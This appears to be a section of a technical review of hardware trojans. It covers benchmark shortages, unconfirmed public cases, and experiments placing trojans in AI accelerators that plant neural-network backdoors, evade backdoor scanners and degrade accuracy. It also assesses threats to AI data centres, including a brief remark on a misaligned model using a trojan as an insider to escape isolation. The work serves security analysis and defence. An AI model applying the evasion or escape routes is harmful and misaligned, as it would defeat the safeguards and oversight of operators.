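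Small hosts also make a detector look more useful than it would be on a large design. Trojan gates make up 5.9 per cent of the serial ports in this experiment, whereas *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* puts the typical share far below 0.1 per cent. On unseen hosts, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.31 per cent of benign gates. At that rate, an average serial port of 215 gates would produce less than one false alarm, while a design with ten million gates would produce about 31,000.

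Researchers still rely on these circuits. In January 2026, *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* used 30 Trust-Hub netlists, of which 22 were versions of the serial port. These 22 contained only 11 different trojans, each built in two manufacturing technologies.

### Newer collections and the empty classes

Automatic insertion was meant to solve the shortage of examples. The software described in *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks* lets a user choose the type of trojan, its activation probability, the number of trigger inputs and the payload. A leading detector did poorly on circuits generated by the software. But Cruz and colleagues criticize such tools for choosing trigger nets by probability alone, since the circuitry around two triggers with the same probability can be very different.

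The MIMIC tool learns from existing trojans and generates more with similar properties. This allows more variety than a single probability threshold does, but it can copy the biases of the original collection. *Trojan Playground* (2023) describes the Trust-Hub set as a small part of what is possible and notes that it lacks state-of-the-art attacks. A model trained only on that set has no examples of the missing kinds.

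*TrojanLoC* introduced a much larger collection, TrojanInS, in 2025. The language model GPT-4.1 altered about 4,000 clean RTL designs to make more than 17,000 with trojans, divided about equally among four effects. More than 4,000 of them should therefore degrade performance, compared with three in the Trust-Hub count. None can do so through physical changes such as thinned wires, because RTL code can't represent them.

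About 80 per cent of the designs in TrojanInS contain trojans, so a tool that flagged every design would be right about four times out of five. The best F1 score for detecting a trojan was 0.99. Each clean design has up to four altered versions, and Xiao and colleagues' warning applies if versions of the same design appear in both the training and test data.

The industrial-scale set of November 2025 has netlists with up to 1.78 million nodes. Its builders trained three detectors on Trust-Hub circuits and tested them on these larger designs. One lost much of its sensitivity at 212,000 nodes and couldn't process the four largest designs. The best one kept working at every size it was tested on, with an accuracy of 49 to 70 per cent. Because the payloads are harmless, the set doesn't test whether a detector can recognise real damage.

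In July 2026, Popryho and colleagues used a public set of designs with up to 9.87 million nodes. The trojans' triggers include counters, and their payloads flip bits, leak signals or disable resets. The largest design has 171 trojan nodes, or 0.0017 per cent. Their detector, which needs no labelled examples, ranked 90 per cent of those trojan nodes among the most suspicious tenth of the design, which would still leave an inspector about 987,000 nodes to check.

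Both large sets represent attacks at the design stage, and Popryho and colleagues exclude layout changes and parametric and analog trojans. The best recent addition for fabrication-stage attacks is the public release from the 7-nanometre contest in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. It includes layouts and tools for attacking and defending them, but no manufactured chips.

*An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) comes closest to covering packaging. It combines five triggers with three payloads to make 150 altered circuit-board designs, but these trojans sit between chips rather than inside a chip's package.

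| Class with few or no Trust-Hub examples in 2017 | Newer examples | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | None in these collections | The whole class |
| Fabrication | Layouts from the 7-nanometre contest | Manufactured chips that researchers can share |
| Assembly and package | 150 circuit-board designs | Changes inside the package |
| Degraded performance | About a quarter of the trojans in TrojanInS | Thinner wires and weaker transistors |
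| Memory | A trojan in a memory controller | The memory itself |

The memory-controller trojan is one of the three benchmarks that passed all of Krieg's conditions. Otherwise, the newer collections have added far more examples to the design phase than to any of the empty classes. The reason is probably cost and access, since a language model can alter thousands of RTL files, while a researcher needs a foundry to make even one chip. The imbalance is not evidence that real attackers prefer the design phase.

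### Public cases in fielded chips

The case with the most technical evidence is the ProASIC3, an FPGA in which Skorobogatov and Woods reported undocumented access in 2012. If somebody installed it as a way in, it would be a design-phase Trojan with an external trigger (a secret key that the user sends) and a payload that includes leaking the customer's design. Skorobogatov and Woods called it a backdoor. Microsemi, the chip's maker, denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security and said the access was to an internal test facility.

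The two sides disagree mainly about what the access was for and whether customers could block it. Nobody has shown that a foundry added it, and even if the maker intended it as a backdoor, it would fall outside the narrower definition of a trojan.

The Syrian radar case of 2007 has a clearer story but much weaker evidence. A remote kill switch in the radar's processor would be an externally triggered trojan that denies service, and it could have been inserted at almost any phase from design to distribution. But no independent laboratory can look for the switch because the processor is still unidentified. Jamming or an intrusion into the radar's software could also explain why the radar failed.

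In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server circuit boards from the American company Supermicro, which would be an attack during assembly. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and Bloomberg did not produce a board that others could examine. Even if confirmed, this would be a hardware trojan only in the broader sense, because the agents would have added a chip to a board rather than changed the circuit of an existing chip.

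None of these is a confirmed trojan from a foundry, and no such case appears to be on public record. In 2023, Krieg, like Sisejkovic and colleagues, knew of no real incident of any kind. The working trojans in A2 and in the key-leaking encryption chips came from researchers who had ordered the silicon themselves.

### What the absence of confirmed cases can mean

The absence of cases is informative only to the extent that people would have found and reported them. Suppose that K chip designs in use contain trojans, and that each has a probability d of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none has become public is:

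P(silence) = (1 − d)ᴷ

If d were 50 per cent, the chance of no reports from five such designs would be only 3 per cent. With a hundred designs and d at 1 per cent, the chance would be 37 per cent. The table gives the largest number of designs for which that chance is at least 5 per cent.

| Chance that a trojan becomes public | Largest number of designs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
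| 0.1% | 2,994 |

Nobody knows d, but it can't be higher than the chance that somebody examines the chip closely, because the examiner must also recognise the trojan and be willing to publish. If people examined one design in a hundred, caught half of the trojans and published half of what they caught, d would be 0.25 per cent. About 1,200 designs with trojans could then exist, and it would still not be very surprising if nobody had published a finding. These inputs are invented, so the result shows only how strongly the conclusion depends on them.

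The value of d also differs between classes. A trojan that shut down thousands of servers would give their owners a strong reason to investigate, though they might blame a bug. A leak through power consumption leaves the outputs correct, and a time bomb that hasn't triggered has had no effect to investigate. The lack of cases is therefore better evidence against trojans that have already caused widespread, visible failures than against dormant ones or quiet leaks.

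A lack of reported trojans cannot raise the probability that they exist, because it is at least as likely if there are none. It is therefore not a sign that trojans are common and well hidden. If someone thinks a particular chip has a 50 per cent chance of containing a trojan, and expects a 10 per cent chance of hearing about it if it does, then hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 47 per cent.

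Such attacks might also be rare for ordinary reasons. An attacker can often get similar access with fewer resources through stolen passwords or software flaws, and a foundry caught altering chips could lose its customers. Krieg considers an attack that combines software and hardware more reasonable than one in hardware alone, because attackers have limited resources.

If a confirmed case appears, it will probably involve a trojan that was relatively easy to find or had effects that were hard to ignore, so its class would be a poor guide to what else might be in use.

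## Experiments with trojans in AI accelerators

The evidence about trojans in AI chips comes from experiments.

An AI accelerator does the arithmetic of neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a function to the sum:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as an input. Training sets the weights. In a network that classifies images, the last layer produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

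### What an accelerator contains

AI accelerators do most of their computation in multiply-accumulate units, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a common arrangement of these units called a systolic array, which Google's TPU chips use. The units form a grid and pass data from one to the next, which reduces traffic to and from memory.

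A trained network is usually too big to fit on the chip. *Evil from Within*, by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, studies a Xilinx accelerator with 34 banks of on-chip memory, each with 2,048 lines of 16 bytes. That is about 1.1 megabytes, half of it for weights. A load engine fetches weights and input data from external memory in pieces, an array does the calculations, and a store engine writes the results back. The main processor controls these steps through a separate port.

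Triggers and payloads could sit in any of these parts.

| Part | Possible trigger | Possible payload |
|---|---|---|
| Load engine | A particular address or data value | Replacing weights or copying them |
| On-chip memory | Rare values on the nets around it | Erasing or altering stored weights |
| Multiplier array | An unusual activation, or none | Wrong or late products |
| Output stage | A counter of results, or an unusual activation | Changing the network's answer |
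| Control port | A command or a sequence of commands | Halting the chip or bypassing access checks |
| Links to other chips | A message from another chip | Leaking, corrupting or blocking data |

The best-documented experiments concern the first four parts. For the control port, there is some indirect evidence. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated the port of an open accelerator design from NVIDIA and sent it 31 requests. The port passed 30 of them on to the accelerator's internal units without checking the sender's privileges, and the other went to an unused address. The missing check is not a trojan, and the rest of the chip may filter requests before they reach the port. But if a design relies on such a filter, a trojan that disabled it might give an ordinary program access to the accelerator's memory interfaces.

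### Weights replaced inside the chip

The designers of an accelerator don't know which networks their customers will run. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the network often doesn't exist yet when the factory makes the chip. So an attacker who wants a car to misread stop signs can't build the necessary weight changes into the trojan.

They therefore designed a trojan that an attacker can program later. It leaves the factory with no replacement weights in its memory. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the network, works out which weights to change and loads the new values into the trojan. The network's files do not change, so checking them does not reveal the attack.

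The new weights create a backdoor, meaning that the network behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in its input, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern a trigger, but "patch" is used here to avoid confusion with the trigger in the circuit.

The trojan can store only a few weights, so Warnecke and colleagues looked for a backdoor that changes as few as possible. They retrained the last layer of a copy of the network to minimise:

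E(normal) + E(patched) + λ × (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₘ|)

The first term is the error on ordinary images. The second measures how far the network is from assigning patched images to the attacker's chosen class. Each δ is the change to one weight, and λ sets how much these changes count.

An attacker can instead penalise the number of changed weights and ignore the size of each change. In software, this produced a backdoor with only two changed weights, but it failed at the next step, quantisation, in which the accelerator stores each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest weights. If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, a weight of 0.05 falls on step 191. If an attacker raises one weight to 0.3, the steps become twice as wide and the same 0.05 falls on step 95. One large change can therefore alter the stored value of almost every other weight. In the experiment,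 quantisation turned two changes into 43,739, far too many for the trojan to hold. With the penalty on size, seven weights had to change, and quantisation added no others.

Warnecke and colleagues put the trojan in the load engine of a commercial Xilinx accelerator that runs on an FPGA. The accelerator ran VGG-16, an image classifier they had trained on German traffic signs. They made the backdoor with 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city and needed no access to the training data.

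With 30 replaced weights, the accelerator classified 78.15 per cent of patched stop signs as "right of way". The patch covered 6.25 per cent of the image. Accuracy on normal images was about 94 per cent, almost the same as the clean network's after quantisation. Before quantisation, the clean network's accuracy was 97.43 per cent. With more replacements, the success rate levelled off at about 83 per cent. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24 per cent and added no clock cycles. The success rates are for single images, and do not give the chance that a car would fail to stop, because a car photographs a sign many times as it approaches.

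The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069 per cent of the network's parameters. That figure seems to be their share of the last layer, which has 1,024 × 43, or about 44,000, weights. Their share of the whole network is far smaller.

The trojan is meant to have its own programming interface, but the prototype lacks one. Warnecke and colleagues instead loaded the weights by updating the FPGA's configuration. A manufactured chip has no such configuration to update, so it would need the interface, which would add to the circuit. The researchers expect the attack to work on chips like Google's TPU but did not test this.

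The trojan activates when the accelerator loads data from a particular memory address. A different network stored at that address would presumably receive the replacement weights too and might make strange mistakes. A software update that moved the original network to a different address would stop the trojan until the attacker reprogrammed it.

Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an owner could compare the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantised network run in software. Comparing raw scores should work better than comparing only the answers. The trojan replaces the weights for every image, with or without a patch, so some scores should differ even when the answer is right.

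### An attack split between the network and the chip

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) considered a customer who sends a neural network to an outside firm and gets back a custom chip to run it. The firm has the network before it finishes the chip, so its trojan doesn't need to be programmable.

The attacker alters one to three neurons so that their activations become unusually high when a patch appears in the image. A small circuit in the chip monitors these neurons and, when their activations are high enough, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. The patch causes a misclassification only if the altered network runs on a chip with this circuit.

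Amgain and colleagues trained an ordinary backdoored network and found that no single neuron clearly separated patched images from clean ones. With such a network, the circuit would have had to monitor many neurons, which would have made it much larger.

With one neuron altered, the networks assigned the attacker's target class to every patched image in all four image collections tested. Altering three neurons worked slightly less well. The results in the table are from LeNet, a very small network, for handwritten digits and from VGG-16 for the other collections.

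| Images | Normal accuracy before | Normal accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 97.97% | 97.13% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 92.9% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 71.6% | 68.8% | 93.0% |

On a clean chip, the altered networks assigned at most 0.6 per cent of patched images to the attacker's class. This explains why tools that scan networks for backdoors did badly. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch that makes a network give a wrong answer, and no such patch exists for the altered network on its own.

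Two tools that examine individual images flagged at least 81 per cent of the patched images for a conventional backdoor, but Neural Cleanse and another network scanner missed that backdoor as well. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the same tools catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time, which is true of only some of them.

Amgain and colleagues call the circuit undetectable, but their evidence for this is weaker. They synthesised it for a 45-nanometre process, but they report no manufactured chip and did not test the circuit against any hardware detection methods. The three-neuron circuit takes up about 100 square micrometres, which is 0.1 per cent of the area of their VGG-16 accelerator and less than 0.01 per cent of that of a larger accelerator for another network, ResNet-18. But it increases the VGG-16 accelerator's power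 use by 3.39 per cent, about 170 times the relative increase that Saravanan and colleagues measured for their trojans in an encryption circuit. A tester with a clean chip for comparison might well notice this increase. On the ResNet-18 accelerator, which uses far more power, the increase is only about 0.01 per cent.

The circuit also depends on the number format. It reads either the sign of a 32-bit floating-point number or the exponent, which gives the number's rough size. The Xilinx accelerator uses 8-bit fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, so the trojan would need a different comparison there.

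Because the circuit makes the final decision, it can combine several conditions. In a small test, a version that required two patches fired every time both were present and never for just one. Amgain and colleagues also describe triggers that activate after patches appear in a certain order or after a set number of images, but they report results only for the simple combinations.

### A counter added by the design software

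FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA design with separate circuits for each layer. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) modified the compiler to add a trojan to the last layer, where it can change the network's output scores. The attacker needs neither the customer's network nor the training data, because the compiler adds the trojan to whatever network it receives.

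The trigger is a counter of images. In one version the trojan acts on every fifth image, and in another it acts on the fifth and all later ones. Ahmed and colleagues ran both on an FPGA board with a network that had scored 84.19 per cent on CIFAR-10. When the payload forced the answer to one class, the permanent version reduced accuracy to 10.00 per cent, which is what a network with ten equally common classes gets by always giving the same answer. The periodic version reduced it to 69.80 per cent. This is close to the expected figure, since four fifths of the images keep the old accuracy and one fifth fall to 10 per cent:

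0.8 × 84.19 + 0.2 × 10 = 69.35

Payloads that swapped two scores or lowered one did less damage. The mildest combination cost only 0.90 percentage points.

FINN's check missed the trojan because it tests one input and resets the design each time, so the counter never reaches five. An ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would have exposed it almost immediately. Ahmed and colleagues chose five to make the experiment easy to repeat, but an attacker could choose a much larger number. Because the counter counts images, a 32-bit version would take 25 days to fill at this board's 1,995 images a second, compared with 43 seconds if it counted cycles of the board's 100 MHz clock.

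The added logic was large for a trojan. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, the trojan added up to 6.71 per cent more lookup tables and up to 7.49 per cent more flip-flops. Much of this increase is probably due to the trojan having to collect a full set of scores before it can change them. An owner who compiled the same network with a trusted copy of FINN would see the difference.

### Choosing the weights that matter most

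An attacker who only wants a network to perform badly could corrupt weights at random, but most have little effect. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* ranks them with partial derivatives. If L is the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, a small change Δw to one weight changes the loss by about:

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw

The weights with the largest estimated effect are the best targets. Six trojans based on this ranking were tested on a real FPGA board running LeNet-5, a small network for images. They lowered its accuracy gradually, to 15.2 per cent in the worst case, and added at most about 0.30 per cent more logic. IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses* explains that a gradual decline is hard to detect because the accelerator still appears to work.

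*Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Frman, Moulood and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds sensitive weights by corrupting weights in groups, measuring the loss of accuracy and dividing the most damaging groups until single weights remain. On small networks this took 65 seconds, compared with 780 seconds for testing every weight separately.

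The experiments tested two payloads on five combinations of network and dataset. Setting the chosen weights to zero reduced accuracy by an average of 26.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for the same number of randomly selected weights. Reversing the signs of the chosen weights reduced accuracy by 48.1 points. In one network for pictures of clothing, reversing the signs of two weights reduced accuracy from 92.7 to 12.8 per cent.

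The formula gives one reason why reversing a sign does more harm. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, while reversing it changes it by −2w, so the estimated effect is twice as large. (The estimate is unreliable for changes this big, and the two payloads often used different numbers of weights.)

There are several reasons to doubt the exact figures. Frman and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the training or test data, yet their software needs labelled data to choose the weights. They also chose the weights and measured the damage on the same fifth of each dataset, which probably exaggerates the damage. For one medical dataset, that fifth contained only 61 patients.

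The hardware part is also less developed. The trigger is a combination of rare values with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the added circuit takes up 0.4 per cent of the area. If the probability is per image, a test with 10,000 images would have about a 10 per cent chance of activating the trojan. The accuracy figures come from software simulations in which the weights stay corrupted. An accelerator that reloads its weights for every image, as the Xilinx one does for large networks, would undo the damage almost immediately unless the trigger fired again.

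### Adders that age too quickly

The attack by Heidary and Joardar rewires a multiplier without adding components. A multiplier contains many full adders, small circuits that each add three bits. The order of the bits doesn't affect the result, so an attacker can swap the wires at an adder's inputs without changing any output. But the swap changes which transistors spend the most time under electrical stress. With the worst arrangement, a few of them age much faster than the rest and slow the whole multiplier.

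Heidary and Joardar simulated the effect of rewiring the adders on the slowest path of an 8-bit multiplier in a 22-nanometre process. After four simulated years, the rewiring had added 29 per cent to the multiplier's delay on top of normal ageing. In a faster type of multiplier, it added 48 per cent.

Manufacturers leave a safety margin for ageing, so the simulation included one large enough for the worst normal ageing over four years. Accuracy stayed the same until the extra delay exceeded this margin, then began to fall. After four years with every adder rewired, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51 percentage points for image classifiers, by 26 for a network for chemical compounds, and by about 14 for the language model BERT.

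The result for BERT doesn't show that language models resist the attack, because BERT only had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, and guessing is right about half the time. A network that starts at 90 per cent accuracy can lose only about 40 points on such a task before it does no better than guessing, compared with 80 points on a task with ten equally common classes. Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder language tasks.

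Nobody has confirmed these figures in silicon, and temperature, voltage and workload would vary over four years of real use. An owner might also restore much of the accuracy by slowing the clock. But the attack has a practical advantage over most of the others because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network.

### Triggers in images and activations

| Experiment | Trigger | Payload | Insertion phase |
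|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | A memory address, then a patch in the image | Replaces weights to cause a chosen error | Design or fabrication, with programming after delivery |
| Amgain and colleagues | High activations that a patch causes | Raises the score of a chosen class | Design or fabrication, with an altered network |
| Ahmed and colleagues | A counter of images | Changes the scores | Design, through the compiler |
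| Frman and colleagues | A combination of rare values | Corrupts stored weights | Design or fabrication |
| Heidary and Joardar | None, or ageing | Late results from multipliers | Third-party IP or fabrication |

The counter and the rare values fit the usual classes well. Ahmed's trojan is also a working example for Trust-Hub's "development environment" level, which had none in 2017.

A patch is harder to classify. It is user input, like many cheat codes, but a conventional cheat code is an exact sequence of bits. Amgain and colleagues mention an earlier trojan of this kind, by Ye and colleagues, that compares 72 bits from a small square of the image with a stored pattern. A larger pattern needs a larger circuit, and any change in the light would alter the bits. If the network detects the patch instead, the circuit can stay small, and the patch can work in many images. The attacker may not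 need access to the computer, because a camera will capture a sticker on a road sign.

The memory address triggers the circuit in Warnecke's trojan, which never checks for the patch. Once the attacker has programmed the trojan, it replaces weights whenever the network runs, so someone inspecting the circuit would find it active almost all the time. Someone testing the car would see it act only when a patch appears. A useful record would list both the memory address and the patch as triggers.

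Multiplying the probabilities of rare nets doesn't help much in estimating how often either trojan would activate by accident, which depends on how often ordinary scenes resemble the patch. The normal accuracy of the HAMLOCK networks was the same with and without the altered chip, to a tenth of a percentage point. That makes frequent accidental activations unlikely but can't rule out one in several thousand images, which a camera taking 30 pictures a second would capture within minutes.

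The insertion phases also don't account for trojans that are incomplete when they enter the chip. Warnecke's trojan has no specific payload until the attacker programs it, much like the hidden firmware in King's processor. Part of the HAMLOCK attack is in the network's weights, which are software, so replacing the network would disable the attack without any change to the chip.

Heidary and Joardar's attack changes only which wire goes to which input, so it fits neither the functional nor the parametric type. It is closer to parametric because the logic stays the same and the harm comes from delay.

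For most payloads, "changed functionality" and "degraded performance" are also hard to tell apart. A multiplier that gives a wrong product is broken, but a neural network gives some wrong answers even without a trojan. If accuracy falls from 84 to 83 per cent, each new error looks like an ordinary one, and only a comparison with a trusted copy can trace it to the chip.

### Small networks and untested data-centre chips

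The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights in its original form, and large language models can have thousands of times as many. Those models use transformers, a type of network that Frman and colleagues did not test. They note that their search for sensitive weights might need changes to work on transformers.

The hardware in these experiments is also easier to attack than a commercial AI chip. Three used FPGAs, and the other three relied on simulation or synthesis. None involved manufacturing an accelerator with a trojan, so it isn't known whether an attacker could fit these circuits into the layout of a large processor.

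The attackers also have a great deal of access. Warnecke and colleagues consider it realistic for states and multinational companies to alter the chip and later gain access to the device and its network, as their attack requires. HAMLOCK's attacker receives the network from the victim. On a general-purpose accelerator, that attacker would also have to control the software that assigns neurons to multipliers, so that the altered neurons run on the altered hardware. The two attacks that need no knowledge of the network, through the compiler and through ageing, can ruin its accuracy but can't make it respond to a particular sticker.

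No one appears to have published a test of a working trojan in a data-centre GPU or in an accelerator running a large language model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) states that trojans in GPUs or TPUs could corrupt models, add backdoors or extract information, but it cites earlier work and describes no test of its own. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs from their study. The closest work may be a 2026 paper in *IEEE Micro* by Dharavath and colleagues on accelerators for transformers and other networks. Ahmed and colleagues cite it as an example of trojans that severely reduce accuracy with very little added hardware.

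Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's designers, told Help Net Security that monitoring activations should also work for language models on FPGAs and custom chips, though the payloads may differ. Raising one score is enough to misclassify a photograph, but a language model generates text one token at a time, so an attacker who wanted a particular false statement would have to influence many choices in a row. Bhunia's group is now working on attacks of this kind.

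## Which classes matter most for AI accelerators

Several published threat assessments describe what an AI company has to protect, but none appears to rank trojan classes for AI chips. An attacker might want to steal a model's weights, silently change its outputs or training, stop a whole fleet of chips, slowly degrade them, or use one customer's access to a shared machine to take over the rest of it. A trojan class matters if it helps with one of these aims and the attacker has no easier way to achieve it.

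### What the threat assessments cover

The US research organisation RAND (2024) focuses on the theft of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, one of which is to compromise the equipment a company uses, including its GPUs. They chose weights because the data, research and computing needed to produce them are expensive (training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million), and because a thief can run a stolen model without the owner's restrictions.

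RAND deliberately left attacks on a model's integrity and availability out of the study, so its focus on theft is not evidence that sabotage matters less. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain attacks are but largely agreed about ordinary hacking. A later RAND report applies the same method to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and lists 44 ways to steal them.

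Security Level 5 is RAND's name for protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't get companies there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for data centres at that level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and aims to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy.

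They also warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. In their draft, they ask buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but only to confirm that the security features work. A chip with a dormant trojan would pass these tests, which check that the host computer can't read protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity, and that it rejects unsigned firmware.

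*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, by two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, emphasizes sabotage more. They argue that attackers are moving away from privilege escalation towards slowing AI systems down, flooding them with false positives and reducing their accuracy. Their examples show that such attacks are possible, but are weaker evidence that attackers now prefer them.

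### Stealing weights, or only the key

An accelerator has to decrypt weights before it can compute with them, so a trojan inside it is well placed to read them. Getting them out is harder. Copying a two-terabyte model over a link takes 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second but 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

Thiergart and colleagues' defence keeps the weights in an enclave inside a network with no outside connections, and caps the enclave's outgoing data rate in hardware. A device separate from the accelerators enforces the cap, so a trojan in an accelerator can't raise it, but a trojan in that device could.

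A trojan could leak the key that protects the weights in storage or transit more easily than the weights themselves, because a 256-bit key takes about four minutes to leak at one bit a second. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen disk, since the draft standard sends large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Algorithmic insights are also small, but a trojan that handles only arithmetic would have trouble recognising them.

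### Changing what a model learns or answers

A trojan that corrupts results doesn't need to send data out of the network, so isolating the network does little to stop it. The harm could be greatest during training, because every later copy of the model will have the same damage.

In a common arrangement, N chips each process different data and work out a gradient, a set of suggested changes to the weights. The system then applies the average:

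g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

If one chip adds an error e to its gradient, the average moves by only e/N. With 10,000 chips, the error shrinks ten-thousandfold. An error large enough to survive that would probably cause a visible jump in the training loss. But if all the chips contain the same trojan and add the same error, the average moves by the full e. An attacker who wants to influence training therefore does better to alter the design or the masks than to swap a few devices in transit. (Large models also divide each calculation among several chips, so one chip's error can spread further than the formula suggests.)

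Choosing the error e is the harder problem for the attacker. Training tolerates some random noise, and which error would be useful, for example to plant a backdoor, depends on the network. The attacker would therefore need a programmable trojan like Warnecke's and a way to reach the chip later.

An owner can look for silent changes by repeating some calculations on another maker's chips. If a trojan alters one result in a million and the owner rechecks 1 per cent of all results, the checks would catch about ten altered results a day in a service that produces a billion. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, which could hide small changes.

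### Stopping a fleet

A payload that halts the chip may need only one gate. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model running on the chip or receive any data back, and one message could stop every chip that receives it. If chips rent for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day in lost rent, and the damage would be much greater if a government or an army relied on them.

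The owner would notice the stop immediately but too late to prevent it, though restarting the chips might bring them back. The attacker would probably get only one use out of the trojan, because engineers around the world would then start examining the same chip. This limit makes the trojan better suited to a state in a crisis than to a criminal.

Buying from several suppliers limits the harm any one of them can do. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices from two makers on each link between sites, but for other components they ask for multiple suppliers only where feasible. A company that has written its software for one maker's accelerators can't easily switch half its fleet to another's.

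### Wearing chips out

Slow degradation is the easiest goal for an attacker to disguise. A foundry can cause it with a parametric change that needs no trigger, network connection or knowledge of the model. If 100,000 chips run 5 per cent slower, their owner loses the equivalent of 5,000 chips and may well blame ordinary manufacturing variation.

A large fleet makes the slowdown easier to measure, though. If the speed of normal chips has a standard deviation of σ, the average speed of n chips is uncertain by about σ/√n. With σ at 3 per cent and 10,000 chips from each of two batches, each average is uncertain by only 0.03 per cent, so a gap of 1 per cent between the batches would be obvious. If the foundry altered every batch in the same way, there would be no gap, and the whole product would just be slower than expected.

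### Escaping from a rented share

In a shared data centre, the attacker can be a customer. The customer's own program can trigger the trojan, and their network connection can carry the stolen data out, which removes two of the main difficulties of other attacks. The trojan only has to disable the isolation between customers, much as the memory attack on King's processor disabled the protection between programs.

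Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's processor. A trojan in either the Blackwell chip or the host processor might therefore defeat the isolation. The attacker would gain access to only one machine at a time, but could rent many.

A laboratory that owns an isolated fleet has no outside customers, but it may still run AI models in confined environments. Thiergart's group treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. Such a model would have to know about the trojan to use it.

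| Aim | Scale of harm | Way out of the network | Would the owner notice? | Insertion phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal weights | Permanent loss of secrecy for a model | Wide for weights, narrow for a key | Probably for terabytes, probably not for a key | Design, third-party IP or fabrication |
| Change outputs or training | Up to every copy of a model | None | Only by comparing results | Design or fabrication, in nearly all the chips |
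| Stop a fleet | Every chip that receives the signal | None | Not before the stop, immediately afterwards | Design, third-party IP or fabrication |
| Degrade chips | A few per cent of capacity, or early replacement | None | The slowdown perhaps, the cause rarely | Fabrication, or a hard block of third-party IP |
| Take over a shared machine | All customers on one machine at a time | The attacker's rented connection | Perhaps from the intruder's later activity | Design, or fabrication if the privilege net is known |

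### A trigger in 100,000 chips

The Ethernet controller trojan T710 would take an average of 330,000 years to fire by accident on one chip at 1.5 GHz. A large AI company has far more than one chip. With 100,000 of them running all year, the number of clock cycles is:

100,000 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹

Multiplying this by T710's probability of 6.43 × 10⁻²³ gives 0.30 accidental firings a year, or about one every three years. The chance of at least one accidental firing over a five-year working life is about 78 per cent.

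This estimate assumes that a trigger from a network circuit would behave the same way in an accelerator. It also assumes that each chip has one copy of the trigger, that the chips never sit idle, and that the trigger has an independent chance of firing in every cycle. But an accelerator contains many copies of the same units. If the trojan were in a unit with 100 copies per chip, the trigger would fire by accident somewhere in the fleet about every 12 days.

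Chips that work on the same model may handle the same values. If the fleet consists of groups of 1,000 chips that always process identical data, the average number of firings stays the same, but they come 1,000 at a time, about once every 3,300 years. Operators would notice 1,000 chips failing together, even though they might miss a single faulty chip.

The table gives the rate for triggers of different rarity under the original assumptions.

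| Trigger | Probability per cycle | Accidental firings across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| RS232-T1200 | 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹ | 12,700 a second |
| 64 random bits | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 256 a year |
| EthernetMAC10GE-T710 | 6.43 × 10⁻²³ | One in 3.3 years |
| 96 random bits | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹ | One in 17 million years |

In a fleet, a trigger at Waksman's threshold for a negligible chance of activation during tests, about 2⁻⁶⁴, would fire about five times a week.

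A trojan that triggers by accident won't necessarily be exposed. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, most of them due to hardware. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions a day. If a trojan halted one chip every three years, engineers would probably replace the chip and move on.

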